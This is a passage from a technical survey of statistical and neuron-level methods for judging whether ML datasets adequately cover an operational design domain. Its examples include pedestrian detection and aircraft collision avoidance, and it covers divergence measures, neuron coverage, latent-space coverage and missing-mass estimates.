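| Good | 0.05–0.15 | 0.10–0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15–0.30 | 0.20–0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30–0.50 | 0.30–0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

On this scale, the illumination data are "good" by D and "moderate" by V, even though they contain only a fifth of the pedestrians expected on unlit nights. A single figure for the whole parameter can hide a large shortage in a rare condition, so an assessor should check the individual rows as well.

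D becomes infinite if a bin with a positive target share is empty. Stefani and colleagues avoid this by setting the share of each empty bin to a floor of 0.000001. If the ten pedestrians on unlit nights had instead been in daylight, D would rise to 0.51, a fail. With a floor of 0.0001 it would be 0.28, which is only "moderate", so a developer who reports D has to report the floor too. The order of the two distributions also matters. If the divergence were Σ qᵢ · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ), an empty bin would add nothing to it, even though a missing condition is the main thing the developer wants to find.

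None of these measures takes the order of the bins into account. If every pedestrian who should be at 10–20 metres is at 20–40 metres instead, the result can be the same as if they were all at 40–80 metres. The Wasserstein distance does reflect order, because it measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. *Domain-centric ADAS datasets* (Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz) uses it to compare object distances in six large driving data sets with a uniform target.

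### Why the chi-squared test rejects large data sets

The amount that a given mismatch adds to the expected chi-squared statistic is proportional to the number of examples, n. Suppose a parameter has 100 bins with equal targets, and half the bins have 1 per cent too many examples while the other half have 1 per cent too few. Random variation alone gives a statistic of about 99, and the test rejects above 123. With 2,000 examples, the mismatch adds 0.2 to the expected statistic, which is far too little to notice. With 1.97 million examples, it adds 197, and the test almost always rejects the data even though the mismatch is just as harmless.

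Stefani and colleagues found this in August 2026 with recordings of that size from simulated aircraft encounters. The test rejected every parameter, including time to closest approach, which they had expected to pass because its distribution was almost uniform by design. Changing the number of bins did not help.

Sample size is probably not the only reason, because the test assumes independent examples and successive rows in these recordings come from the same encounter. Copying every row ten times would multiply χ² by ten without adding any information. Counting encounters instead of rows would reduce this problem, but with enough encounters a negligible mismatch would still fail the test.

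Small data sets cause different difficulties. In EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023), the agency and the supplier Collins Aerospace examined a neural network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. According to Stefani and colleagues, the project compared the durations of individual flight phases with normal distributions prescribed in the ODD. It mainly used the chi-squared test, but also others such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares cumulative distributions and needs no bins. The project reported that the chi-squared test could reject data that visibly matched the target, and that it was unreliable when bins had few or no expected examples. Changing the significance level could reverse the result, but the developer would have to justify the new level.

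Stefani and colleagues chose V because it does not grow with n. However, it can make a small data set look worse than it is. A random sample of 1,000 examples in 100 bins typically has a V of √(99/1,000), or 0.31, which is "poor" on the proposed scale. The developer should therefore compare V with the value expected from chance alone.

### The results of the collision-avoidance study

The study covers VerticalCAS (VCAS in the paper) and its horizontal counterpart, HCAS. Stefani and colleagues had no real encounter data, so they set the targets from expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. They used 20 bins for intruder speed and 100 for every other parameter. The last column of the table is the printed V multiplied by the square root of one less than the number of bins, for reasons explained below.

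| Parameter | Target | Bins with data | D | V as printed | V rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS relative altitude | normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 | 0.1682 | 1.67 |
| VCAS own vertical rate | normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 | 0.2357 | 2.35 |
| VCAS time to closest approach | uniform | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 | 0.013 |
| HCAS range to intruder | uniform | 100% | 0.0236 | 0.0212 | 0.21 |
| HCAS bearing | uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 | 0.2782 | 2.77 |
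| HCAS relative heading | uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 | 0.5563 | 5.54 |
| HCAS intruder speed | uniform | 100% | 0.0444 | 0.0202 | 0.088 |
| HCAS time to closest approach | uniform | 100% | 0.0019 | 0.0060 | 0.060 |

Relative altitude has data in nearly all its bins but fails on divergence. A bin counts as filled if it contains one row, even if the target requires thousands. Most of the data lie within 500 feet of zero, whereas the normal target spreads over the whole range from −2,800 to 2,800 feet. Most of the divergence comes from altitudes between a few hundred and about 2,000 feet above or below zero, where the data fall well short of the target. D is an average logarithm, so a value of 1.04 means that conditions drawn from the target are typically 2.8 times rarer in the data than in the target (e^1.04 ≈ 2.8). The figure of 89.65 per cent is slightly odd, since 100 bins can only give whole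 percentages.

Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that this failure partly reflects the broad normal distribution used as the target, because aircraft in realistic encounters tend to be close in altitude. The failure therefore does not necessarily mean the data are bad. The target for the aircraft's own vertical rate has a similar problem, because it describes ordinary flight, while the simulated aircraft responds to advisories by climbing or descending at a few particular rates.

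The excellent result for time to closest approach is equally uninformative. Each simulation records this time at a fixed rate as it counts down, so the distribution is nearly uniform whatever the aircraft do. The comparison also ignores rows outside the ODD's range of 0 to 40 seconds, although the recorded times cover a range 3.7 times as wide.

Stefani and colleagues require every bin to contain data before they accept a divergence as evidence of representativeness. Four of the eight parameters fail this condition. The rule guards against gaps, but it is a requirement for completeness, and even a representative sample can be incomplete.

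### A problem with the printed values of V

The paper concludes that D and V complement each other, partly because V is more favourable than D for relative altitude, own vertical rate and bearing. The following check, which is not in the paper, suggests that this difference comes from an error in calculating V.

Let r be the ratio of a bin's observed share to its target share p. Because both sets of shares add up to one, D is the sum of p · (r − 1 − ln r) over all bins, while V² is the sum of p · (r − 1)². An empty bin contributes more to D than to V², but the floor limits the difference. For a bin with a target share of 2.5 per cent, r cannot fall below 0.00004, and at that value the bin contributes about nine times as much to D as to V². D therefore cannot exceed roughly ten times V² with bins this narrow.

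For relative altitude, the printed V of 0.1682 gives V² = 0.028, so D should be below 0.3 instead of 1.04. A divergence of 1.04 would require a V of at least about 0.32. Of the eight parameters, only relative heading satisfies this limit. A rough estimate for altitude also suggests a much larger V. If the target put 40 per cent of its probability within 500 feet of zero and the data put 90 per cent there, dividing altitudes into just those inside and outside that range would give a V of about 1.0, and finer bins could only raise it.

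The values suggest that Stefani and colleagues divided χ² by the number of bins minus one as well as by the sample size. They describe V as normalised by the sample size "and the degrees of freedom", although their formula divides only by the sample size. Reversing the extra division gives the last column of the table. For small mismatches D should be about half of V², so the rescaled values for HCAS range and time give expected divergences of 0.022 and 0.0018, close to the printed 0.0236 and 0.0019. The explanation does not fit intruder speed, where the same calculation gives 0.004 but the printed value is 0.0444, so there may be another error.

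If the rescaling is right, relative altitude, own vertical rate and bearing fail on both measures, and HCAS range drops from "excellent" to "moderate". The paper attributes the apparent disagreement between the measures to empty bins, which inflate D. Empty bins cannot explain the disagreement for bearing, where only about one bin in a hundred is empty. With a uniform target, that bin contributes 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.000001), or 0.09, of the total divergence of 1.12.

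### Images

These tests need a label for each example, and EASA expects them to be used for operating parameters with few dimensions. For the pedestrian detector, they can show whether enough images are from unlit nights, but not whether those images resemble the unlit nights the car will encounter, because nobody can specify a target distribution for pixels.

The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports on a two-year project in which three organisations tested methods for EASA. They worked with tables of collision-avoidance data, images and speech, and one of their intended applications was finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft. The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. None of the tested methods could isolate even a subset of these factors, mostly because the methods were not designed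 to measure either property. The consortium calls the methods' results "fuzzy" and says they require rigorous expert analysis. Experiments on numerical representations of speech gave no helpful results.

The consortium still rejected few of the methods. It recommends using the ODD to specify the data in advance and the trained model's behaviour to find gaps in the data. A developer can therefore use such methods to look for problems in an image set, but a satisfactory result from any one of them is weak evidence that the set is representative.

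### Matching each parameter does not match the combinations

Data can match the target for every parameter and still contain the wrong combinations. If the developer expects 30 per cent of encounters at night and 20 per cent in rain, a dataset could match both figures without including any encounters on rainy nights.

| Condition | Expected share | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 58% | 50% |
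| Rainy day | 12% | 20% |
| Dry night | 22% | 30% |
| Rainy night | 8% | 0% |

The data contain exactly the expected 30 per cent night and 20 per cent rain, so D and V are zero for both parameters. Across the four combinations, however, V is 0.42 and D is 0.86 with the floor used above, both of which fail. The data contain no rainy nights, although the developer expects them in 8 per cent of encounters.

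The aircraft simulations have a similar weakness. The filled bins of the three VCAS parameters could combine to fill up to 58 per cent of all cells (0.8965 × 0.6435 × 1), but the VerticalCAS grid had data in only 3.36 per cent. The two measurements used different ranges and bins, but those differences are probably too small to explain the gap. Dependence between the parameters is a more likely cause. For example, the simulated aircraft starts its avoidance manoeuvre about 30 seconds before the closest approach, so the data probably include few steep climbs before then.

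The developer therefore also needs a target for the combinations, which cannot be calculated from the shares of the individual parameters alone. If 30 per cent of operation is at night and 20 per cent is in rain, rainy nights could make up anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent. Multiplying the two shares gives 6 per cent, which is correct only if rain is equally common by day and by night. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis if the developer has to assume independence.

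A Bayesian network can represent these dependencies by recording how the probabilities for one parameter depend on the values of others. But the tables of conditional probabilities soon become too large to maintain. The pedestrian detector's 540 possible cells require 539 probabilities if every parameter may depend on every other, compared with 13 if the six parameters are treated as independent.

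*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, published in September 2026, offers a compromise. The developer specifies the distribution of each parameter and describes the dependencies as functions, such as temperatures being higher in summer than in winter. Algorithms then complete the model using couplings, which are joint distributions that preserve the given distributions of the individual parameters. The paper demonstrates this for obstacle detection on automatic trains. The developer can use the resulting model to draw representative test cases and re-evaluate earlier test results. This makes the assumptions easier to state and change, but someone still has to know how strong the dependencies are, for example between rain and the time of day.

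For continuous parameters, statisticians often use a copula, which describes the dependence between parameters after converting each value to its percentile. The developer can then model the dependence separately from each parameter's distribution. The choice of copula matters most for rare combinations. Suppose heavy rain and dense traffic each occur 1 per cent of the time. If they are independent, they coincide 0.01 per cent of the time. A normal copula with a correlation of 0.5 gives about 0.13 per cent, and a Student t copula with the same correlation and four degrees of freedom gives about 0.29 per cent. Ordinary driving data might fit both copulas about equally well, even though heavy rain and dense traffic coincide more than twice as often under the Student t copula.

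### When the target is uncertain

A target estimated from a few recordings can be wrong by a wide margin. In November 2025, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues proposed reporting an interval for representativeness to reflect this. The developer states an expected share y for each combination and a strength n₀, which is the number of observations that this prior belief is worth. If k of n operational recordings show the combination, its estimated share is

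(n₀ · y + k) ÷ (n₀ + n).

The developer uses a range of values for n₀ instead of a single one. Suppose experts expect 5 per cent of encounters to be on unlit nights, with n₀ between 5 and 20. If none of the first 20 recorded encounters is on an unlit night, the estimate lies between 1 and 2.5 per cent. If 4 of the first 200 are, the range narrows to between 2.1 and 2.3 per cent.

The method compares the estimated shares with those in the test set using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. In the example above, the distance for rain and night is 0.16. This is also the largest difference between the expected and actual probability of any group of conditions.

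The interval reflects only the choice of n₀, so it is narrower than the real uncertainty, and an assessor should not read it as a confidence interval. For 4 out of 200, sampling error alone gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 5 per cent.

The paper's demonstration is also weaker evidence than it appears. It uses 1,600 generated scenarios covering 32 combinations of weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed, and deliberately over-represents difficult ones. Yet the reported distance from expected operation is only 0.0011 to 0.0045, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues interpret as high representativeness. The three distances they give, for n₀ of 5, 10 and 20, all equal 0.366 · n₀ ÷ (n₀ + 1,600), as they would if the test scenarios had also been used as the operational recordings. If so, the distance is close to zero because the calculation mostly compares the test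 set with itself. The researchers acknowledge that both distributions often come from the same limited data, and leave this dependence to future work.

### When to over-sample dangerous conditions

Over-sampling is the right choice when a rare condition is dangerous and the developer needs to know how often the system fails in it. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 10 per cent of people on unlit nights and 1 per cent elsewhere, and 5 per cent of encounters are on unlit nights. The overall miss rate is then 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45 per cent. The table compares two sets of 1,000 independent tests.

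| | 50 tests on unlit nights | 300 tests on unlit nights |
|---|---|---|
| Expected plain average | 1.45% | 3.7% |
| Expected average with target weights | 1.45% | 1.45% |
| Standard error of the weighted average | 0.37 points | 0.37 points |
| Standard error of the rate on unlit nights | 4.2 points | 1.7 points |

In this example, over-sampling makes the estimate for unlit nights much more precise without making the overall estimate worse, as long as the developer weights the results by the target shares. An unweighted average would greatly overstate the miss rate. A low representativeness score is no reason to reject such a set if the developer over-sampled on purpose and documented the weights.

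The weighted average still depends on the target. If only 2 per cent of encounters are on unlit nights, the overall rate is 1.18 per cent. The images within each condition must also be representative. Three hundred images from one unlit road would not support the estimate, because weighting cannot correct for missing roads.

For some parameters, the hazard should determine the minimum amount of data, regardless of how often the condition occurs. Diviš and colleagues calculated that a car at 130 km/h needs about 93 metres to stop when braking at 7 m/s², even with no reaction delay. Three of the six data sets they examined contained no labelled pedestrians or vehicles beyond that distance. Weighting cannot produce a failure rate for a condition that has no examples, so a developer building a motorway function from one of those three would have to collect more data.

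## Measuring coverage inside the network's own representation

A network can process two examples in the same cell very differently. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that steers a car from camera images. It correctly turned left on one image of a road, but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

A developer can look for such differences by measuring coverage over the numbers that a network computes from each image. Neuron coverage counts the units of the tested network that respond. Generative-model coverage uses a second network to learn a short numerical description of valid images, then counts combinations of values in that description. Embedding coverage measures distance or diversity in the features of a model already trained, usually on other images.

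### Counting active units

Each unit (or neuron) of a network outputs one number for each image. Pei and colleagues count a unit as covered if this number exceeds a threshold t on at least one test image:

neuron coverage = (units whose output exceeds t on at least one image) ÷ (all units).

DeepXplore proposed neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage because, in most of the systems it tested, a single random image executed all of the code but activated less than 10 per cent of the units. Its reasoning was that a unit that never responds during testing may hide faulty behaviour, as an untested branch of a program may.

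Their own example shows a weakness in this reasoning. They imagine a network that mistakes a clown for a car because its "nose" and "red" units respond together. A picture of an ordinary face and a picture of a red car would cover both units without revealing the fault. Neuron coverage counts units one at a time, so it can miss faults that arise only from combinations, as can counting each ODD parameter separately.

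The result also depends heavily on the threshold, t. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, scaled each layer's outputs from 0 to 1 and measured coverage for sets of 100 images. Average coverage across eight networks was 86 per cent with t = 0, 23 per cent with t = 0.2, 5 per cent with t = 0.5 and 1 per cent with t = 0.75. Differences in threshold may explain why published figures seem to contradict one another. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can bring neuron coverage close to 100 per cent, while Pei and colleagues found that the whole MNIST test set covered only 58 to 84 per cent of units with t = 0.25.

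Researchers have proposed several refinements. Most of them first record the range of each unit's output on the training data.

| Measure | What the test images have to reach |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Each of k equal sections of the unit's training range |
| Boundary coverage | Values below and above the unit's training range |
| Strong activation coverage | Values above the unit's training range |
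| Top-k coverage | A place for the unit among the k most active in its layer |
| Modified condition/decision coverage | Changes in one layer that alter a unit in the next |

Suppose a unit's output ranged from 0 to 8 in training, and four test images give 1, 3, 3.5 and 9. With k = 4, the images cover two of the four sections (0–2 and 2–4). The 9 is above the training range, so it counts towards boundary and strong activation coverage. Both measures count only outputs outside the training range, so test images that closely resemble the training data will score near zero on them.

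*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun et al., 2022) provides DNNCov, a tool that calculates all of these measures as well as plain neuron coverage. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser et al., 2020) focuses on the units that matter most to the network's decisions. Its measure and the unrelated input distribution coverage discussed below are both abbreviated IDC, so an assessor should check which one a report uses.

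### Whether higher neuron coverage finds more failures

Early results were encouraging, but coverage may not explain them. The images that Pei and colleagues generated had 34 per cent higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random images, and exposed thousands of errors. Their method searched for images that both activated new units and made similar networks disagree, and the search for disagreement could have found the errors on its own. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that this is the likelier explanation for such results in general.

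Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link more directly. They began with sets of 100 images and two standard attacks, which make small changes to an image until the network gets it wrong. They then added a term to the attacks that rewards spreading activity over more units. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets with different levels of neuron coverage. They used eight networks, including two that predict steering angles. For each combination of network, attack and threshold, they correlated coverage with three properties of the test sets, counting a correlation of at least 0.7 as strong.

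| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images on which the attack succeeded | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural appearance of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of predictions over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The correlations with attack success varied widely between networks. For ResNet56, five of the eight were between 0.5 and 0.6, while one for DenseNet121, tested on the same collection of photographs, was −0.83. A developer therefore could not assume that a positive correlation on one network would hold for another.

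The experiment is strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests. It is weaker evidence about ordinary photographs, because the added term competes with the attack. The attacks succeeded on 65 per cent of images without the term, 53 per cent with it at its lowest strength and 35 per cent at its highest, so some of the negative correlations come from the experiment's design. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they found a lack of correlation, not of causation, and do not call the measure useless.

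Other studies reached similar conclusions. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, retrained networks on images from a coverage-driven generator. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that they found that the networks' quality did not rise with coverage and that an ordinary attack was more effective than the generator. A 2019 paper reports the finding in its title, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*.

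*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* is the study closest to the pedestrian detector. It altered images with natural transformations, corruptions and attacks, and found several thousand cases of incorrect behaviour. Retraining on such cases improved the detectors' performance by 26 to 64 per cent on average, depending on the type of robustness, but the study found no evidence that the coverage measures contributed to the improvement. In all of these experiments a "failure" is an error on an altered image, and none tracked a system in operation.

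### Units that in-ODD data cannot reach

A coverage figure also needs a sensible denominator. Fraunhofer and Bosch researchers Gannamaneni, Akila and colleagues (2022) examined this in *The Good and the Bad*, using a network small enough to analyse completely. The network counts how many of four numbers are positive, and its ODD is numbers between −1 and 1. It has three hidden layers with 12, 10 and 6 units and is more than 99 per cent accurate.

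For each unit, a solver either found an input that activates it or proved that none exists. When the solver could use any input, six inputs were enough to activate all 28 hidden units. When it could use only inputs from the ODD, some units in the second and third layers were impossible to activate. Sampling 100 million inputs from the ODD reached the same incomplete coverage, but sampling alone could not have shown whether the remaining units were impossible to activate or just rarely activated.

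The researchers also used the solver to find a set of inputs that would make each unit active at least once and inactive at least once. When the search was not restricted to the ODD, seven of the ten inputs it returned lay outside the ODD. On those seven, the network's loss (the measure of error that training minimises) was at least ten times the highest value on the training data. A developer who tries to cover the last few per cent of unit states may therefore test the network on inputs it was never meant to handle.

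This resembles the problem of impossible cells in an ODD grid, but is harder to solve. An engineer can work out that the sun cannot be in view at night, but nobody can tell by inspection which units of a vision network will never respond within the ODD. Gannamaneni and colleagues note that their solver does not scale to such networks. If in-ODD images activate 93 per cent of the units, the other 7 per cent could reflect a gap in the data, or they could be units that no in-ODD image can activate.

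Counting pairs of units makes the denominator much larger. The image classifier VGG-16 has about 316,000 units but 8.2 billion pairs of units in neighbouring layers, by the same study's count. Even in the toy network, some combinations of active and inactive units were impossible for any input.

The study's larger experiment, on a VGG-16 network trained to classify small photographs, suggests why plain coverage rises so quickly at first. If a unit responds to a random image with probability p, then t independent images cover it with probability

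1 − (1 − p)ᵗ.

A unit that responds to half of all images is almost certain to be covered after ten images, but one that responds to one image in ten thousand has a 10 per cent chance of being covered after a thousand. In the experiment, random noise also covered more of the trained network than real photographs did.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa warned in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) that invalid inputs can raise measured coverage. In conventional software, an invalid input usually exercises only the code that checks for errors, but a neural network processes valid and invalid images with the same units. They sorted the images that DeepXplore generated for a small digit classifier into valid and invalid ones. The valid images covered 38.5 per cent of the units and the invalid ones 55.8 per cent. Combining the two sets did not raise coverage above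 55.8 per cent, so discarding every valid image would not have lowered it.

### Counting combinations in a learned description

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa's answer was to measure coverage over valid images only. Their input distribution coverage (IDC) uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together on the images. The encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called latent values, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the image from them. Training also pushes the latent values towards independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) had earlier proposed dividing each latent value into sections of equal probability and requiring an image in every full combination. IDC instead counts combinations of a few latent values, in the same way as pairwise coverage. It works as follows:

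1. A filter discards test images that do not seem to come from the distribution of the training images.
2. The encoder converts each remaining image into latent values.
3. The method drops "noise dimensions", latent values that hardly change from one image to another.
4. It calculates how far the list of latent values lies from the origin, and discards images that are implausibly near or far.
5. It divides each latent dimension into bins of equal probability and records the bins of every image.
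6. It counts the combinations of t bins that occur and divides by the number that are possible.

Step 4 is needed because points from a normal distribution in many dimensions concentrate in a shell around the origin. In eight dimensions, 99.99 per cent of them lie between 0.62 and 5.8 from the origin. In step 6, a combination counts as possible only if a solver finds that it can occur within the shell. Symmetry between the dimensions reduces the number of combinations to check, for example from 1,000 to 220 with ten bins and t = 3.

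With 8 latent dimensions and 20 bins in each, there are 28 pairs of dimensions and 400 bin combinations per pair, or 11,200 pair cells. There are 56 × 8,000 = 448,000 triple cells, and all eight dimensions together give 20⁸, or 25.6 billion, full cells. In this case, the shell excludes some of the full cells, such as those where all eight values are within 0.12 of zero, but none of the pair or triple cells.

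If the latent values are independent and normal, n random valid images are expected to cover a share 1 − (1 − 1/400)ⁿ of the pairs. For triples, 1/8,000 replaces 1/400.

| Random valid images | Pairs | Triples | Full cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 1.2% | 0.0000004% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 12% | 0.000004% |
| 10,000 | almost exactly 100% | 71% | 0.00004% |

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa used triples in their main experiments because coverage of pairs saturated too early. They chose 20 bins because, with that number, the standard test sets of 10,000 images each covered at most 80 per cent of the triples. The table suggests that much of this coverage is due to the number of images. An assessor should compare a reported percentage with what a random sample of the same size would reach, since a set of 10,000 images with 71 per cent coverage may be no more varied than a random sample.

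The measure responds to variety. The researchers tested it on synthetic images of white shapes with five known features: shape, size, rotation and two coordinates. A set containing two of the six sizes covered a median of 61 per cent of the triples. Adding about 12,000 images of a third size raised this to 71 per cent, while adding 221,000 images of the first two sizes raised it only to 63 per cent. Across three versions of the autoencoder, the effect was statistically significant for every feature except rotation, probably because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

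The evidence on failures is less convincing. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa tested classifiers for digits, clothing and small photographs, and found a positive correlation between IDC and the number of misclassified test images. But they built each larger test set by adding images from new bins to the previous one. Neither coverage nor the number of errors can fall as a set grows, so a positive correlation was almost inevitable. A fairer test would compare sets of equal size.

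In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl compared their own latent-space criterion with neuron-based ones on nine models, including some for driving. The results depended strongly on the data set, the network and how the measure was configured. *TEASMA* (2023) notes that IDC has a clear advantage over measures based on the tested network's units because it counts only in-distribution inputs.

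What a coverage percentage measures also depends on the autoencoder. Two autoencoders for the CIFAR-10 photographs each had 64 latent dimensions, but 11 carried information in one and 63 in the other. With 20 bins per dimension, the first has 1.3 million triples to cover and the second has 318 million. Their percentages might still look similar, because each image covers 165 triples in the smaller space and 39,711 in the larger. The latent dimensions also need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, so an empty cell does not show a test driver where to go.

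### Distance and diversity in embeddings

An embedding is the list of features that a trained model computes from an image. A developer can take it from the tested network or from a model already trained on a large collection of photographs, so there is no need to train an autoencoder.

One way to turn embeddings into a coverage figure comes from research on image generators. It requires a reference set, such as images recorded by a test fleet. The developer draws a ball around each reference image that reaches to that image's k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one test image.

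If the two sets come from the same source, the expected value depends only on their sizes. With N reference images and M test images, a ball contains no test image if the k nearest neighbours of its centre are all reference images, so

expected coverage ≈ 1 − (N / (N + M))ᵏ.

With k = 5, the expected coverage is 97 per cent for sets of equal size and 38 per cent if the test set is a tenth as large. These values don't depend on the embedding, and even meaningless features would give them, so the developer can learn something only when the measured coverage differs from them. If simulated test images cover 60 per cent of an equally large reference set instead of 97, the balls they miss show which recordings have no counterpart in the simulator.

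Surprise adequacy uses the tested network's outputs to measure how unusual a test image is compared with the training data. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* describes a version based on kernel density, in which images that are less likely under the training distribution are more surprising. A developer can divide the range of surprise into bins and count how many contain a test image. But this reduces each image to a single number, so a foggy street and a shop mannequin could fall in the same bin.

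Diversity measures describe the whole test set at once. For geometric diversity, the developer scales each embedding to length one, arranges the embeddings as the rows of a matrix V and calculates

diversity = det(V · Vᵀ).

For two images whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of s, this score equals 1 − s². Two nearly identical video frames with s = 0.99 score about 0.02, while two images with s = 0.5 score 0.75. The score cannot rise when the developer adds an image, and it is zero if there are more images than features. It is therefore useful only for comparing sets of the same size, and it does not give the proportion covered.

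Experiments on natural images, using four data sets and five networks, found that the diversity of a test set's image features indicated how many faults it reveals more reliably than neuron-based coverage criteria did. One diversity measure far outperformed those criteria and took less time to compute. This is better evidence for developers of perception systems than the results on attacks, because the images are like those a camera might record. However, the evidence comes from classifiers tested on research data sets, and a correlation across such sets does not establish how many faults remain in a particular system.

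Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) applied a related idea to the layers of the tested network. Their criterion, NLC, assesses the distribution of a layer's outputs, including how widely they spread, instead of counting active units. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) showed that NLC violates two basic requirements of a coverage measure. It is not monotonic, so its value can fall when the test set grows, and it depends on the order of the tests.

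Measures of spread can cause such problems even with a single unit. Suppose its outputs on two images are 0 and 2, which gives a variance of 1. Three more images with an output of 1 reduce the variance to 0.4, although the developer has only added tests. A tool could skip any image that does not increase the variance, but the result would then depend on the order of the images. If the three images with an output of 1 come first, the tool keeps one of them and ends with a variance of 0.67 instead of 1. Kim and colleagues also doubt whether the test sets used to validate NLC were ranked correctly. An incorrect ranking would weaken the evidence that NLC identifies better test sets.

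### Conditions the measuring model has never seen

All of these methods depend on a trained model, which may be unable to represent a condition missing from its training data. Suppose the pedestrian detector's ODD includes unlit nights, but the training set has no images of them. The grid shows the unlit-night cells as empty. An autoencoder trained on the same images has no latent dimension for unlit nights, and a test set of daytime images could fill every pair cell. If the developer then adds images from unlit nights, the filter may reject them as invalid, so coverage does not rise. If it accepts them, the encoder may place them in cells that already contain other dark images, such as people in tunnels.

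Neuron coverage has a similar problem. The training data determine what each unit responds to, so there may be no unit that responds specifically to unlit nights. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* makes this objection to testing methods that take the training data and their distribution as given, because such methods cannot reveal weaknesses hidden in those assumptions. It proposes specifying tests from a written model of the domain, prepared independently of training.

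One reply is to measure coverage with a model trained on other, more varied images. A large pretrained model has probably seen dark roads and can separate them from lit ones. However, the developer still needs reference images of unlit nights, because an embedding doesn't list the conditions that ought to occur. The model's features may also leave out details that detection depends on. A pedestrian 80 metres away is about 21 pixels high and perhaps 8 wide, which is less than 0.01 per cent of a 1920 by 1080 image. Removing that person might hardly change the embedding of the whole image. Embedding a crop around each pedestrian is a better choice, although it loses some of the surrounding scene.

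Developers can also use the images that the filter rejects. If an image's labels place it inside the ODD but the filter rejects it, either the filter is wrong or the training data lack something that the specification includes. An engineer should look at the image in either case. Filters make mistakes even when valid and invalid images differ much more than lit and unlit streets do. When Dola, Dwyer and Soffa used an autoencoder to separate photographs of house numbers from photographs of animals and vehicles, it rejected 2.4 per cent of the valid images and accepted 6.2 per cent of the invalid ones.

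The most practical reply is to use learned features alongside the grid. The ODD can determine which cells need data, and the features can then show whether the examples in a cell differ. Suppose a cell contains the required 20 pedestrian examples, but the embeddings of eight of them are as close together as those of consecutive video frames. If an engineer confirms that those eight show the same person in the same place, the cell has only 13 distinct examples and no longer counts as covered.

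## Estimating what the samples have missed

A developer whose data are a random sample of operation can estimate how often the system will meet conditions that are absent from the sample. No statistical method can identify the conditions that nobody thought to list in the ODD.

The claim that few kinds of situation are missing from the data is easily confused with the claim that the missing kinds have little total probability. In the motorway example, four of the twelve grid cells were empty, but they made up only 3 per cent of expected driving. In the rain and night example, only one combination was missing, but it made up 8 per cent of expected encounters. Someone compiling a catalogue of test scenarios may want to know that few kinds are missing. For predicting how often a vehicle will meet an unfamiliar situation, the claim about probability matters more, and it is also much easier to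 support.

### The rule of three

Suppose the pedestrian detector passes n independent tests that the developer drew at random from expected operation. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from ln 20, which is 2.996. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.1 per cent. A detector with a higher failure rate would have passed all 3,000 tests less than one time in twenty, but this does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

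The same calculation works for new kinds of situation. The developer fixes a list of scene types and then records 3,000 fresh scenes. If every scene belongs to a listed type, all unlisted types have a combined probability below 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

The developer has to choose the number of scenes in advance. Suppose unlisted types have a combined probability of 0.1 per cent, and this hardly changes as the developer adds newly found types to the list. Each wait for the next new type then has a 5 per cent chance of lasting at least 3,000 scenes. A developer who keeps recording until a wait lasts that long has a 64 per cent chance of seeing one within 20 waits (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

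### Missing mass

The missing mass is the total probability of the kinds of situation that have not yet occurred in the data. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, calculates it without fresh scenes. If N₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once among n scenes, then

missing mass ≈ N₁ / n.

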